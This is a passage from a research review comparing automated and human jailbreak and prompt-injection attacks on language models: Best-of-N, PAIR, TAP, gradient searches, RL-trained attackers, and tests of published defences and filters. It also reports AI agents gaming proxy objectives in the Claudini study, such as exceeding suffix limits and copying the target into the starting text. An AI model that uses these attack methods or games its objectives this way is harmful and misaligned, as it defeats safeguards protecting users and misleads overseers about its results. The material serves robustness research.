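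A simpler adaptation worked much better. Boreiko and colleagues left the loss unchanged and made the search discard any change that failed the filter. Their filter scored text by how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large collection of writing, and its threshold let through 99.9% of ordinary text. It stopped nearly all GCG and PRS prompts that weren't adapted to it. Adapting the attacks removed most of this protection. PRS then succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter, and GCG on 24%, compared with 28%. Adapted PRS also did far better than attacks designed to produce readable text, such as PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt and averaged 13%.

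A stricter threshold, which let through 95% of ordinary text, kept PRS's success rate to about 25% on Llama-2-7B. But even the lenient threshold rejected 69% of the test requests when the team translated them into Finnish, and 29% in German. Another option is to make attacks require more computation. When the filter used Llama-2-7B's own perplexity instead of pair counts, adapted PRS succeeded just as often, on 62% of requests, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues think this gives a false sense of security. Jain and colleagues are more favourable to defences that increase the computation an attack needs. An attacker with little to gain might give up, though a factor of 4.5 won't deter many.

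### Best-of-N

Some searches need neither gradients nor probabilities. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that scrambles letters, changes capitals and adds character noise to a request, sends it, and has a judge check the reply. If the attempt fails, the program makes a new set of random changes to the original request, without using any information from earlier refusals.

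An attack that makes random changes to a request can succeed if it is repeated enough times. With 10,000 attempts per request, it got harmful replies to 89% of 159 requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave harmful replies to only 0.6% when asked once in plain words. With 100 attempts, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, where the attempts cost $9. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand, because over thousands of attempts even a judge with a small error rate will wrongly count some replies as harmful.

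If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Requests differ greatly in p, which makes the overall success rate climb slowly. Consider three requests:

| Attempts | p = 1 in 10 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
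| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate in their experiments approximately followed a power law,

$$-\ln(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b}$$

The curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts on text predicted the success rate after 10,000 attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average. The two results for Claude above imply a b of about 0.28. At that value, reaching a 95% success rate would take about 3 million attempts.

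In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the exponent rises with N. In his model, attack failures therefore become rare faster than a fixed power law predicts, and 3 million would be an overestimate. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too low for the models on which the attack ended up succeeding most often. But Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. Both curves also depend on every request eventually succeeding, and p could be zero for some requests.

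More attempts help only if they differ from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) notes that this variation has to come from randomness in the prompt or in the target system, and recommends counting how many distinct replies the attempts produce. Hughes and colleagues found that trying 500 altered versions of a prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the same prompt 500 times. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time.

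### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Researchers usually give each attack the number of attempts its inventors chose, so one attack can look better than another just because it had more attempts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark of published attacks, keeps the inventors' settings in order to reproduce their results.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks that were given the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a language model to write prompts, had a success rate of 60.5% after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96% and TAP 91.5%. Across five models, Best-of-N averaged 81%, more than six of the seven attacks that used a language model. On the same models, CodeAttack, a fixed set of eight templates written by people, averaged 91% with at most eight calls per request, which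 was better than most of the automated searches.

Newer models resisted both simple methods. With 20 calls and a different judge, Best-of-N succeeded on 7% of requests for GPT-5, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the templates succeeded on 33%, 11% and 11%. Best-of-N depends on thousands of calls, so the limit of 20 put it at a severe disadvantage. He and colleagues then combined random character changes with code-style templates and a single rewrite by a small language model. This attack succeeded on 85%, 80% and 46% of requests within the same 20 calls. Without the rewrite, it succeeded on only 5% for GPT-5.

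Counting calls to the target leaves out the attacker's own computation, so it doesn't suit GCG, which runs mostly on a model the attacker controls. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted arithmetic operations instead. To succeed on half of the requests to Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion and a set of templates 23 trillion. The study allowed only ten steps, though, and GCG changes one token per step, so at least half of each 20-token suffix was still its starting filler. Boreiko and colleagues let the attacks run much longer, on different models, and GCG had a success rate of 28%, compared with 13% for PAIR. Optimisation seems worth the extra computation only on models that resist attacks requiring less of it.

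Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training on adversarial prompts in natural language. These are the success rates after ten steps:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The training helped against readable attacks and made the model much more vulnerable to GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to GCG's suffixes being unlike anything in the training data. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why GCG's success rate nearly doubled. The increase is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it comes from a single pair of small models, so it doesn't show that safety training on readable prompts generally has this effect.

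### AI agents that write the optimizer

People designed all of these searches. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had AI agents design new ones. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 earlier attack methods. In each of about 100 rounds, it designed and wrote a new optimizer, tested it by having it search for suffixes under a fixed limit on computation, and used the result to plan the next one.

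One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query, and the team tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new method got 80% of them labelled safe, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method given the same computation. A second, independent run reached 75%. (An earlier abstract of the paper gave 40% and at most 10%, so the revised comparison has higher success rates but a smaller ratio between them.)

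The agents also practised on a task with no harmful content, forcing a model to output ten random tokens. The resulting methods then succeeded on all 50 test cases of prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after a program had automatically tuned its settings. The advantage varied by model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the agents' best methods had a loss of 0.27 on new random targets, compared with 2.24 for the best tuned rival. On Llama-2-7B, which the agents had also practised on, the same method did worse than tuned GCG, with a loss of 4.49 against 3.05.

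The agents also sometimes improved their scores on proxy objectives without finding better attacks. Late in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for favorable random seeds and restart from its previous best suffixes. These changes sharply reduced the training loss but didn't help on new queries. GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts that it could copy the random target into the starting text. The resulting method scored extremely well on the practice task but did worse than the tuned older methods on Meta-SecAlign.

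Most of the real progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to escape local optima, such as replacing some tokens at random when progress stalls. To test how much the agents depended on earlier work, Panfilov and colleagues repeated the random-token task with GCG as the only starting method. Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 with the full library to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. In these runs, the agents could still find other published work online, and Claude found a way to speed up GCG.

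Panfilov and colleagues suspect that their set-up limited the agents' originality, since an agent could judge an idea only by running a complete attack. They treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. The lack of new ideas is little reassurance to defenders, because recombining old ones was enough to raise the success rate against the safeguard from 47.5% to 80%.

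## Searches run by language models

A target model's refusal often reveals what caused it. Best-of-N doesn't use this information, but a language model can read the refusal and write a new prompt that avoids the problem, as a person would. Although the agents in *Claudini* wrote code for gradient searches, attacking models more often write the prompts themselves.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, an early attack in which a language model runs the search. PAIR gives an attacker model a harmful goal and instructs it to write a prompt that will make the target comply. A judge labels the target's reply as a jailbreak or a failure. After a failure, the attacker gets the prompt, the reply and the verdict, and tries again. Its context includes all its earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt with no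 history. PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges with up to three attempts each, for at most 90 queries per request, and stops as soon as the judge reports a success.

Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests. Successful searches took 10 queries on average and cost under three cents. GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 queries. PAIR also succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, but only 4% to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2.

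*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) introduced TAP, which extends PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. At each step, an attacker model writes several versions of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards the ones that look unlikely to work, then scores the target's replies to the rest and keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next step. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7. Without branching, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Removing the pruning lowered the success rate by at most 12 points but nearly doubled the number of queries.

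### Planning whole conversations

PAIR and TAP send single messages, usually written by an open model with little safety training. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used stronger closed models as attackers, although these normally refuse such work. An experienced red-teamer among them wrote a conversation that persuaded Claude Sonnet 3.5 to help, and the same conversation worked on models from OpenAI and Google. Once persuaded, the attacker plans an approach, talks to the target for several turns and reviews the result with help from a separate judge. Its failed attempts stay in the history while it tries again. If a strategy keeps failing, the program clears the history and supplies another.

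Kritz and colleagues tested these attackers on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on 97.5% of them against GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 did best against the more resistant Sonnet 3.5, succeeding on 60.5%.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used a simpler set-up in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. They gave four reasoning models one set of instructions and ten turns with each of nine targets. The attacking models planned in a hidden scratchpad before each message. No judge took part in the conversation, so the attacker had to assess its own progress. Three models scored the replies afterwards from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for harmful guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

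The study's headline success rate of 97% is the share of requests that got a 5 from at least one of the 36 pairings (68 of 70). Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a 5 from at least one target on 90% of requests, and Qwen3 235B did so on 13%. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3% (two requests). Top scores were most common on cybercrime, but only about 8% of replies on that topic received one.

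Hagendorff and colleagues consider reasoning essential because DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before replying, got only four top scores in 900 replies as the attacker. But this evidence comes from a single model, and Kritz and colleagues found that models without such reasoning could also attack well when given strategies from expert red-teamers.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

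These attackers relied on skills they already had, but developers can also train a model to attack. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, from the research lab Transluce, treats the problem as inference in reverse. For a chosen behaviour y, the ideal investigator writes each prompt x with probability

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The investigator favors prompts that are plausible as text and likely to produce the behaviour. This is the quantal formula with λ = 1 and a payoff of ln p(x) + ln p(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is the target's reply. The investigator first learns to guess prompts from replies. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for prompts that make y more likely, which requires the target's output probabilities or an estimate of them. Most of the computation happens during training, and a new behaviour then requires only sampling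 new prompts.

OpenAI trained a much larger attacker, mainly for prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a group of models that were learning to resist its attacks. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the text it may replace. It can test drafts on the target and read the full results, sometimes including token probabilities. It earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, but nothing if it breaks the rules, for example by editing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. For jailbreaks, the reward depends on how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Training took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

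### Human habits in machine-written attacks

PAIR's instructions to its attacker use three methods of human persuasion: logical appeals, appeals to authority and role-play. Hagendorff and colleagues also suggested tactics to their attackers, then counted the tactics the attackers used. The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of cases, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and posed a hypothetical situation in 66%. Most of these tactics came from the instructions, and the researchers saw "little additional creativity".

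Human strategies also helped Kritz and colleagues' attacker models most against the more resistant targets, where strategies the models generated themselves were less successful. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) write in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that some useful tricks people discovered, such as putting a request in the past tense, don't emerge naturally from automated methods.

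Reinforcement learning can make an attacker more repetitive. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They then trained an attacker against nine defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. The investigator agents also needed an extra training step to keep their prompts varied.

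An attacker's best response to a target that never changes may be to use a single attack every time. This repetition becomes a weakness when the defender learns the attack or the attacker moves to a new target. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a fixed model did well against that model but worse against others.

Training can also produce attacks that nobody supplied. GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later wrote text that imitated the target's reasoning, and the target treated this text as its own. Wallace and colleagues hadn't seen this attack before, though other researchers found it at about the same time. The team describes GPT-Red's attacks as highly diverse, but bases this on reading examples and gives no measure of diversity.

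Some of the reasoning models quit early. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped after its first success, sometimes because it recognised the harmful content and refused to continue. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Hagendorff and colleagues call this "satisficing", or settling for a good enough result. People tend to give up after failures, but these models gave up after a success, and a program like PAIR's could tell them to continue. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail without quitting. Qwen3 had a problem less typical of human attackers, in that it often told the target what it was planning, or forgot its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

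Refusal by the attacker model is an obstacle only for someone who has to use a closed model. Kritz and colleagues' attacker models sometimes agreed to take part and then stopped, so the team needed a procedure for handling refusals. Panfilov and colleagues instead retrained 22 open models to remove their refusals, which changed their scores on a general knowledge exam by no more than 4 percentage points. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a safety-trained model into an effective attacker, even for goals that weren't in its training.

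### Errors by the judge

An attacker can also stop early because the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 replies. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' most often, 88% of the time, but it labeled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, mislabeled only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. The team chose Llama Guard to keep false successes rare, so PAIR probably discarded some prompts that had worked.

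PAIR sent Claude 2 the full 90 queries for each of 100 requests, and Llama Guard didn't flag any of the 9,000 replies. If judges' errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 7% would have produced a false success in almost every search. Judges seem to recognise plain refusals easily and to make most of their mistakes on partial or evasive answers, which is useful to a defender who wants to deceive them.

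Kritz and colleagues first let the attacker judge its own attempts, and it counted far too many of them as successes. Self-judging worked much better in a study by Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco had five frontier models re-judge every apparent success and required four of them to agree. In one TAP experiment in which the attacker scored its own attempts, 94% of the successes passed this check. In a PAIR experiment with a different target, only 16% did. The panel's ratings varied widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro rating 67% of 6,840 replies harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash rating 20%. The three judges in Hagendorff and colleagues' study agreed only moderately beyond chance, with an average kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement) in the 2025 preprint.

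A better judge doesn't necessarily help the attacker write better prompts. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and a series of judges. Stronger judges were better at picking out the best prompt, but they hardly changed the share of requests for which at least one of 25 prompts worked. An attacker who can check all 25 replies afterwards therefore loses little by using a poor judge, though one who stops at the first success the judge reports could lose much more.

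### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues also used their 22 retrained models to test whether success depends on how capable the attacker is compared with its target. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 29 targets, covering more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with up to 25 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench requests. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, both as fractions, the capability gap is

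$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For each target, they took the success rate s of the best attack by each attacker and fitted the line

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k\delta + b$$

The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. At equal capability δ is zero, and the predicted success rate is 31%. Doubling the target's odds of a correct exam answer, with the attacker unchanged, divides the odds of a successful attack by about 3.3. The median line gives these success rates:

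| Target's score | Attacker at 0.40 | Attacker at 0.62 | Attacker at 0.898 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31% | 68% | 98% |
| 0.62 | 9% | 31% | 89% |
| 0.80 | 2% | 9% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 2% | 30% |

The strongest attacker in the study had an exam score of 0.62. The last column is an extrapolation to 0.898, the score that Panfilov and colleagues assume for a human red-teamer. They forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models surpass them. But an exam score is a crude measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. The team also concedes that people reuse tricks they learned on earlier requests, which its four attacks don't do.

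The table gives reason to doubt that automated attackers are near-best responders in general. Against a target with a capability of 0.40, an attacker of equal capability succeeds on 31% of requests and one at 0.62 succeeds on 68%, though both are fully automated and have the same number of attempts. Working prompts must therefore exist for at least 68% of the requests, and the weaker attacker misses more than half of them. The attacker at 0.62 may be close to a best response against this target, but it succeeds only 9% of the time against a target at 0.80, where the formula predicts 64% for a more capable attacker. On this evidence, whether an attacker is a near-best responder depends on the target.

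General capability is only part of that relation. Four early Llama models resisted far stronger attackers than expected from their exam scores, probably because of their safety training, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the median line. Hagendorff and colleagues increased a target's resistance without changing its capability by adding a fixed instruction to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had turned harmful. DeepSeek-R1's average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86, and only five of the 900 messages sent to it got a reply with the top harm score.

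Exam scores can also understate how well a model attacks. Panfilov and colleagues warned that their formula might fail if training turned a weak model into a strong attacker, though in 2025 such attackers often did poorly against newer targets. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to carry out prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. Without further training, the model had some success against all six other models tested, and its first attempts outperformed a fixed set of attacks on each of them. In the attack on GPT-5 by He and colleagues, most of the gain came from a single rewrite by a small language model. Best-of-N often succeeds without any attacking model whose capability could be measured.

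### Results with current models

Franco tested small open models as attackers against three recent frontier models from Anthropic, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if it passed a panel of five judges.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (some requests only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
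| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

A large capability gap would explain the low rates, but not why Fable 5.1, the newest model, did worst. Its attacker was also newer, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of an older one with 32 billion, which may account for some of the difference. Much of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from not replying at all. Among the prompts each model answered, TAP succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1.

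Most successes came within the first one or two revisions, and further attempts added little. He et al. saw a similar pattern when Best-of-N overtook TAP. The attacker models may stop producing new approaches, or the remaining requests may be harder, which would slow any search. Running a stronger attacker on the remaining requests could help distinguish between these explanations.

The same ambiguity affects the results for GPT-Red. It reliably broke OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, but succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Either few working attacks remain, in which case GPT-Red may still be close to a best response, or GPT-5.6 has learned to resist the attacks GPT-Red tends to find. GPT-5.6 also resisted kinds of attack that OpenAI had kept out of its training, which favors the first explanation, but GPT-Red had generated many of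 those as well. A stronger attacker could find attacks that GPT-Red missed, but if it also failed, working attacks could still exist.

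## People and programs attacking the same targets

Two large datasets that compare people with programs on the same targets seem to give conflicting results about which attacks better. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that attackers who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for attackers who worked by hand. Six months later, Nasr and colleagues reported that their human competitors together succeeded on all 29 shared scenarios, while an automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

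### What Crucible's users did

Mulla and colleagues analysed 400 days of logs, up to March 2025, from Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking AI systems. Many of its 30 language-model challenges involve a string, called a flag, that the model is supposed to keep secret. The site verifies each solution, so attackers don't have to rely on an error-prone judge. The models were fairly weak even at the time, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B.

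In all, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. The median user made only 18, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. About one attempt in 51 succeeded, so many people stopped long before they could expect a success. They didn't necessarily leave quickly, since the median time was 42 minutes on an unsolved challenge and 22 minutes on a solved one.

A few users were far more persistent than the rest, and one sent 37,698 attempts, 18% of the total. The hardest challenge, involving an AI agent with access to outside tools, drew 55,201 attempts from 311 people, 14 of whom solved it.

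Many of these users came to the site through competitions, including one in Singapore, where 598 of the users were based, so they aren't a sample of real attackers. A newcomer trying a puzzle has less reason to persist than someone who wants a model's help with a crime. The median of 18 attempts is good evidence that casual attackers give up early, but weaker evidence about determined ones.

### Sorting people from programs

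The logs don't record whether a user was running a script, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer it. They divided the attempts into 19,823 sessions, with a new session starting after any gap of more than five minutes. A session with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. A statistical classifier and two language models then sorted the less obvious cases. A vote from either language model was enough to label a session automated. (The counts can't all be right, since GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions but the combined total is 868.)

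These rules make the label depend partly on persistence. Someone who tries five prompts and leaves counts as a manual failure, even if the prompts came from a script. Returning to a challenge for more sessions gives a user more chances to be labeled automated, because one session that looks automated is enough. Only 347 of about 6,600 user-challenge pairs were labeled automated. Nearly everyone who gave up at once therefore counts toward the manual success rate, not the automated one.

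The choice of challenges could also distort the comparison. Mulla and colleagues suspect that people automated mainly when a challenge was hard, but their results for individual challenges suggest that this made little difference overall. If people who used automation had succeeded at the manual rate for the same challenge, about 48% would have solved it, almost the same as the 47.6% for all manual attackers.

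Skill is harder to rule out. Crucible provides example code, but a user who writes a script to attack a model probably knows more about models than one who doesn't. The study doesn't report how the same people did by hand on other challenges, which would help. It does report that users who relied entirely on automation for a challenge solved it 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who mixed automation with manual sessions. Some of the second group probably turned to a script after failing by hand, which would mean those challenges were harder than average for them.

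Much of the automated attackers' advantage seems to have come from making more attempts. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts. The paper gives an average of 472.5 for automated sessions, but 868 sessions of that length would contain 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. The other totals imply an average of about 72. On that basis, manual attackers solved a challenge about once every 50 attempts and automated attackers about once every 260.

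In one logged success, a script extracted data from a protected database table on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small variations on the same query. In another, on a different challenge, a person got the flag on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one took 11.6 minutes, partly because people don't bother to write scripts for challenges they can solve by hand in a minute or two.

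In Crucible, a program mostly helped its user keep going, but a person still had to choose what it would vary.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 defences that researchers had already tested and published. For each one, they chose the kinds of attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks included gradient methods, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and human attackers.

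Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Both let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but the automated search beat them more than 95% of the time. RPO, a jailbreak defence, adds a prompt that a program has optimised against known attacks. A trained attacker beat it on 98% of requests, and a gradient search did so on 96%.

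Other developers train the model itself on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, but a trained attacker succeeded on every request. StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection. The attacks on StruQ also succeeded every time, often by imitating the system operator's messages, and the search beat MetaSecAlign almost as often. Years earlier, training image classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks had also given little protection against new ones. Training helped only when developers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, roughly as OpenAI later did with GPT-Red.

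Filters put a separate classifier in front of the model. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor when they protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text. PIGuard already had this problem, as Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

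The remaining two defences rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key to repeat and treats the input as hostile if the model fails to do so. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. A trained attacker got past it in every case by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it. MELON's secret is its dummy task, but the search usually succeeded even without information about that task.

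Seven of the defences can run with different models, so the effect of the defence can be separated from that of the model. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while an attacker plants text in the material the agent reads. The table shows how often the benchmark's fixed attack and the automated search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
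|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini usually protected the agent more than adding a defence to Gemini did. Several defences had some effect against the search when added to GPT-5 Mini, though each search ran only once and results vary between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. Their search could make up to 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, so longer runs alone might not be enough.

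### Hundreds of people and one search

The human attackers came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together they succeeded at least once on every challenge, including those where most attempts failed. The MELON defense, for example, cut the share of submissions that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%. A success rate that low would discourage a person trying alone, but enough people were trying that someone still succeeded.

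The comparison covers 29 scenarios that both the human participants and the automated search attempted. A scenario counts as a human success if any participant solved it. If 100 people each independently have a 5% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A large group of mediocre attackers can therefore solve nearly every scenario, so a 100% success rate for the group is little evidence of how good any one of them is.

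The search ran only once on each scenario. If each run independently had a 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. The real improvement would be smaller, because a run is more likely to fail on a scenario where an earlier run failed, but Nasr and colleagues agree that repeated runs would probably help a lot. They also found that people needed fewer queries, but they counted queries per person. If 100 people can each make 50 queries, together they can make 5,000, compared with 800 for the search.

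A fairer comparison is with individuals, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75% and the search on 69%, a difference of about two scenarios, which is too small to rank that person above the search. The search did better than the other two people. The participants also divided their time unevenly between scenarios, so even this comparison is rough.

The two sides also had different information. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. People didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The competition also rewarded short prompts, so people who had already succeeded spent some of their effort shortening the same attack.

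Such differences are common, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which compares instructions given to human red-teamers and to AI agents. People usually work through simple interfaces and can develop a strategy from the context, while agents need detailed descriptions of attack methods. People's results are often evaluated after the exercise, but agents receive evaluations as feedback while they search. The outcome of a contest therefore depends partly on the quality of the agent's instructions.

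An earlier, much-cited comparison was even less equal. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people try to jailbreak defended models over several turns of conversation. These people succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated attacks on the same defences had reported success rates in the single digits. But the automated attacks used only a single message. The study showed that the defences' test results were misleading, but not that a program would do worse than a person if it could also hold a conversation.

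The two datasets no longer conflict when individual results are considered separately from the group's combined result. The typical Crucible user made few attempts and often solved nothing. In Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, one automated search did about as well as the best individual who attempted all of them, and several hundred people together did better than either. The automated attackers in Crucible were people using scripts, so their success isn't evidence that programs do better without people.

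A service with a few low-stakes secrets may care mostly about how well the typical human attacker does, but a developer who releases a model to the public has to worry about the whole crowd of attackers, since a single success may be enough to cause harm.

### Comparisons from 2026

A larger competition showed the same gap between how often individual attempts succeeded and what the crowd achieved together. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 464 people attack 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful, usually without any sign of it in the agent's final reply. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded against Gemini at least once in each of the 37 scored scenarios, and against Opus in 13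 of them.

Successes continued at a fairly steady rate as attempts accumulated, so the crowd hadn't run out of attacks when the competition ended. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of them every attack came from a single person.

OpenAI then recreated these scenarios to test GPT-Red, the attacker it had trained by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of the model, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These figures may not reverse the 2025 result, because the 13% can't be the crowd's combined result. The crowd broke Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, the smallest share for any of the 13 models in the original competition, so it must have broken GPT-5.1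 in at least 35% of the scenarios that used that model.

The 13% is more likely an average over individual human attacks. In their paper on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average success rate, and say that GPT-5.5 roughly matched that rate when writing a single attack without access to the target. People may have written some of these attacks for other models, whereas GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them. Access to the target doesn't explain all of GPT-Red's advantage, because GPT-5.5 improved with the same access but still did worse than GPT-Red. The comparison shows that a trained program can do far better than a typical human attack, but not whether it would beat all 464 people combined. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

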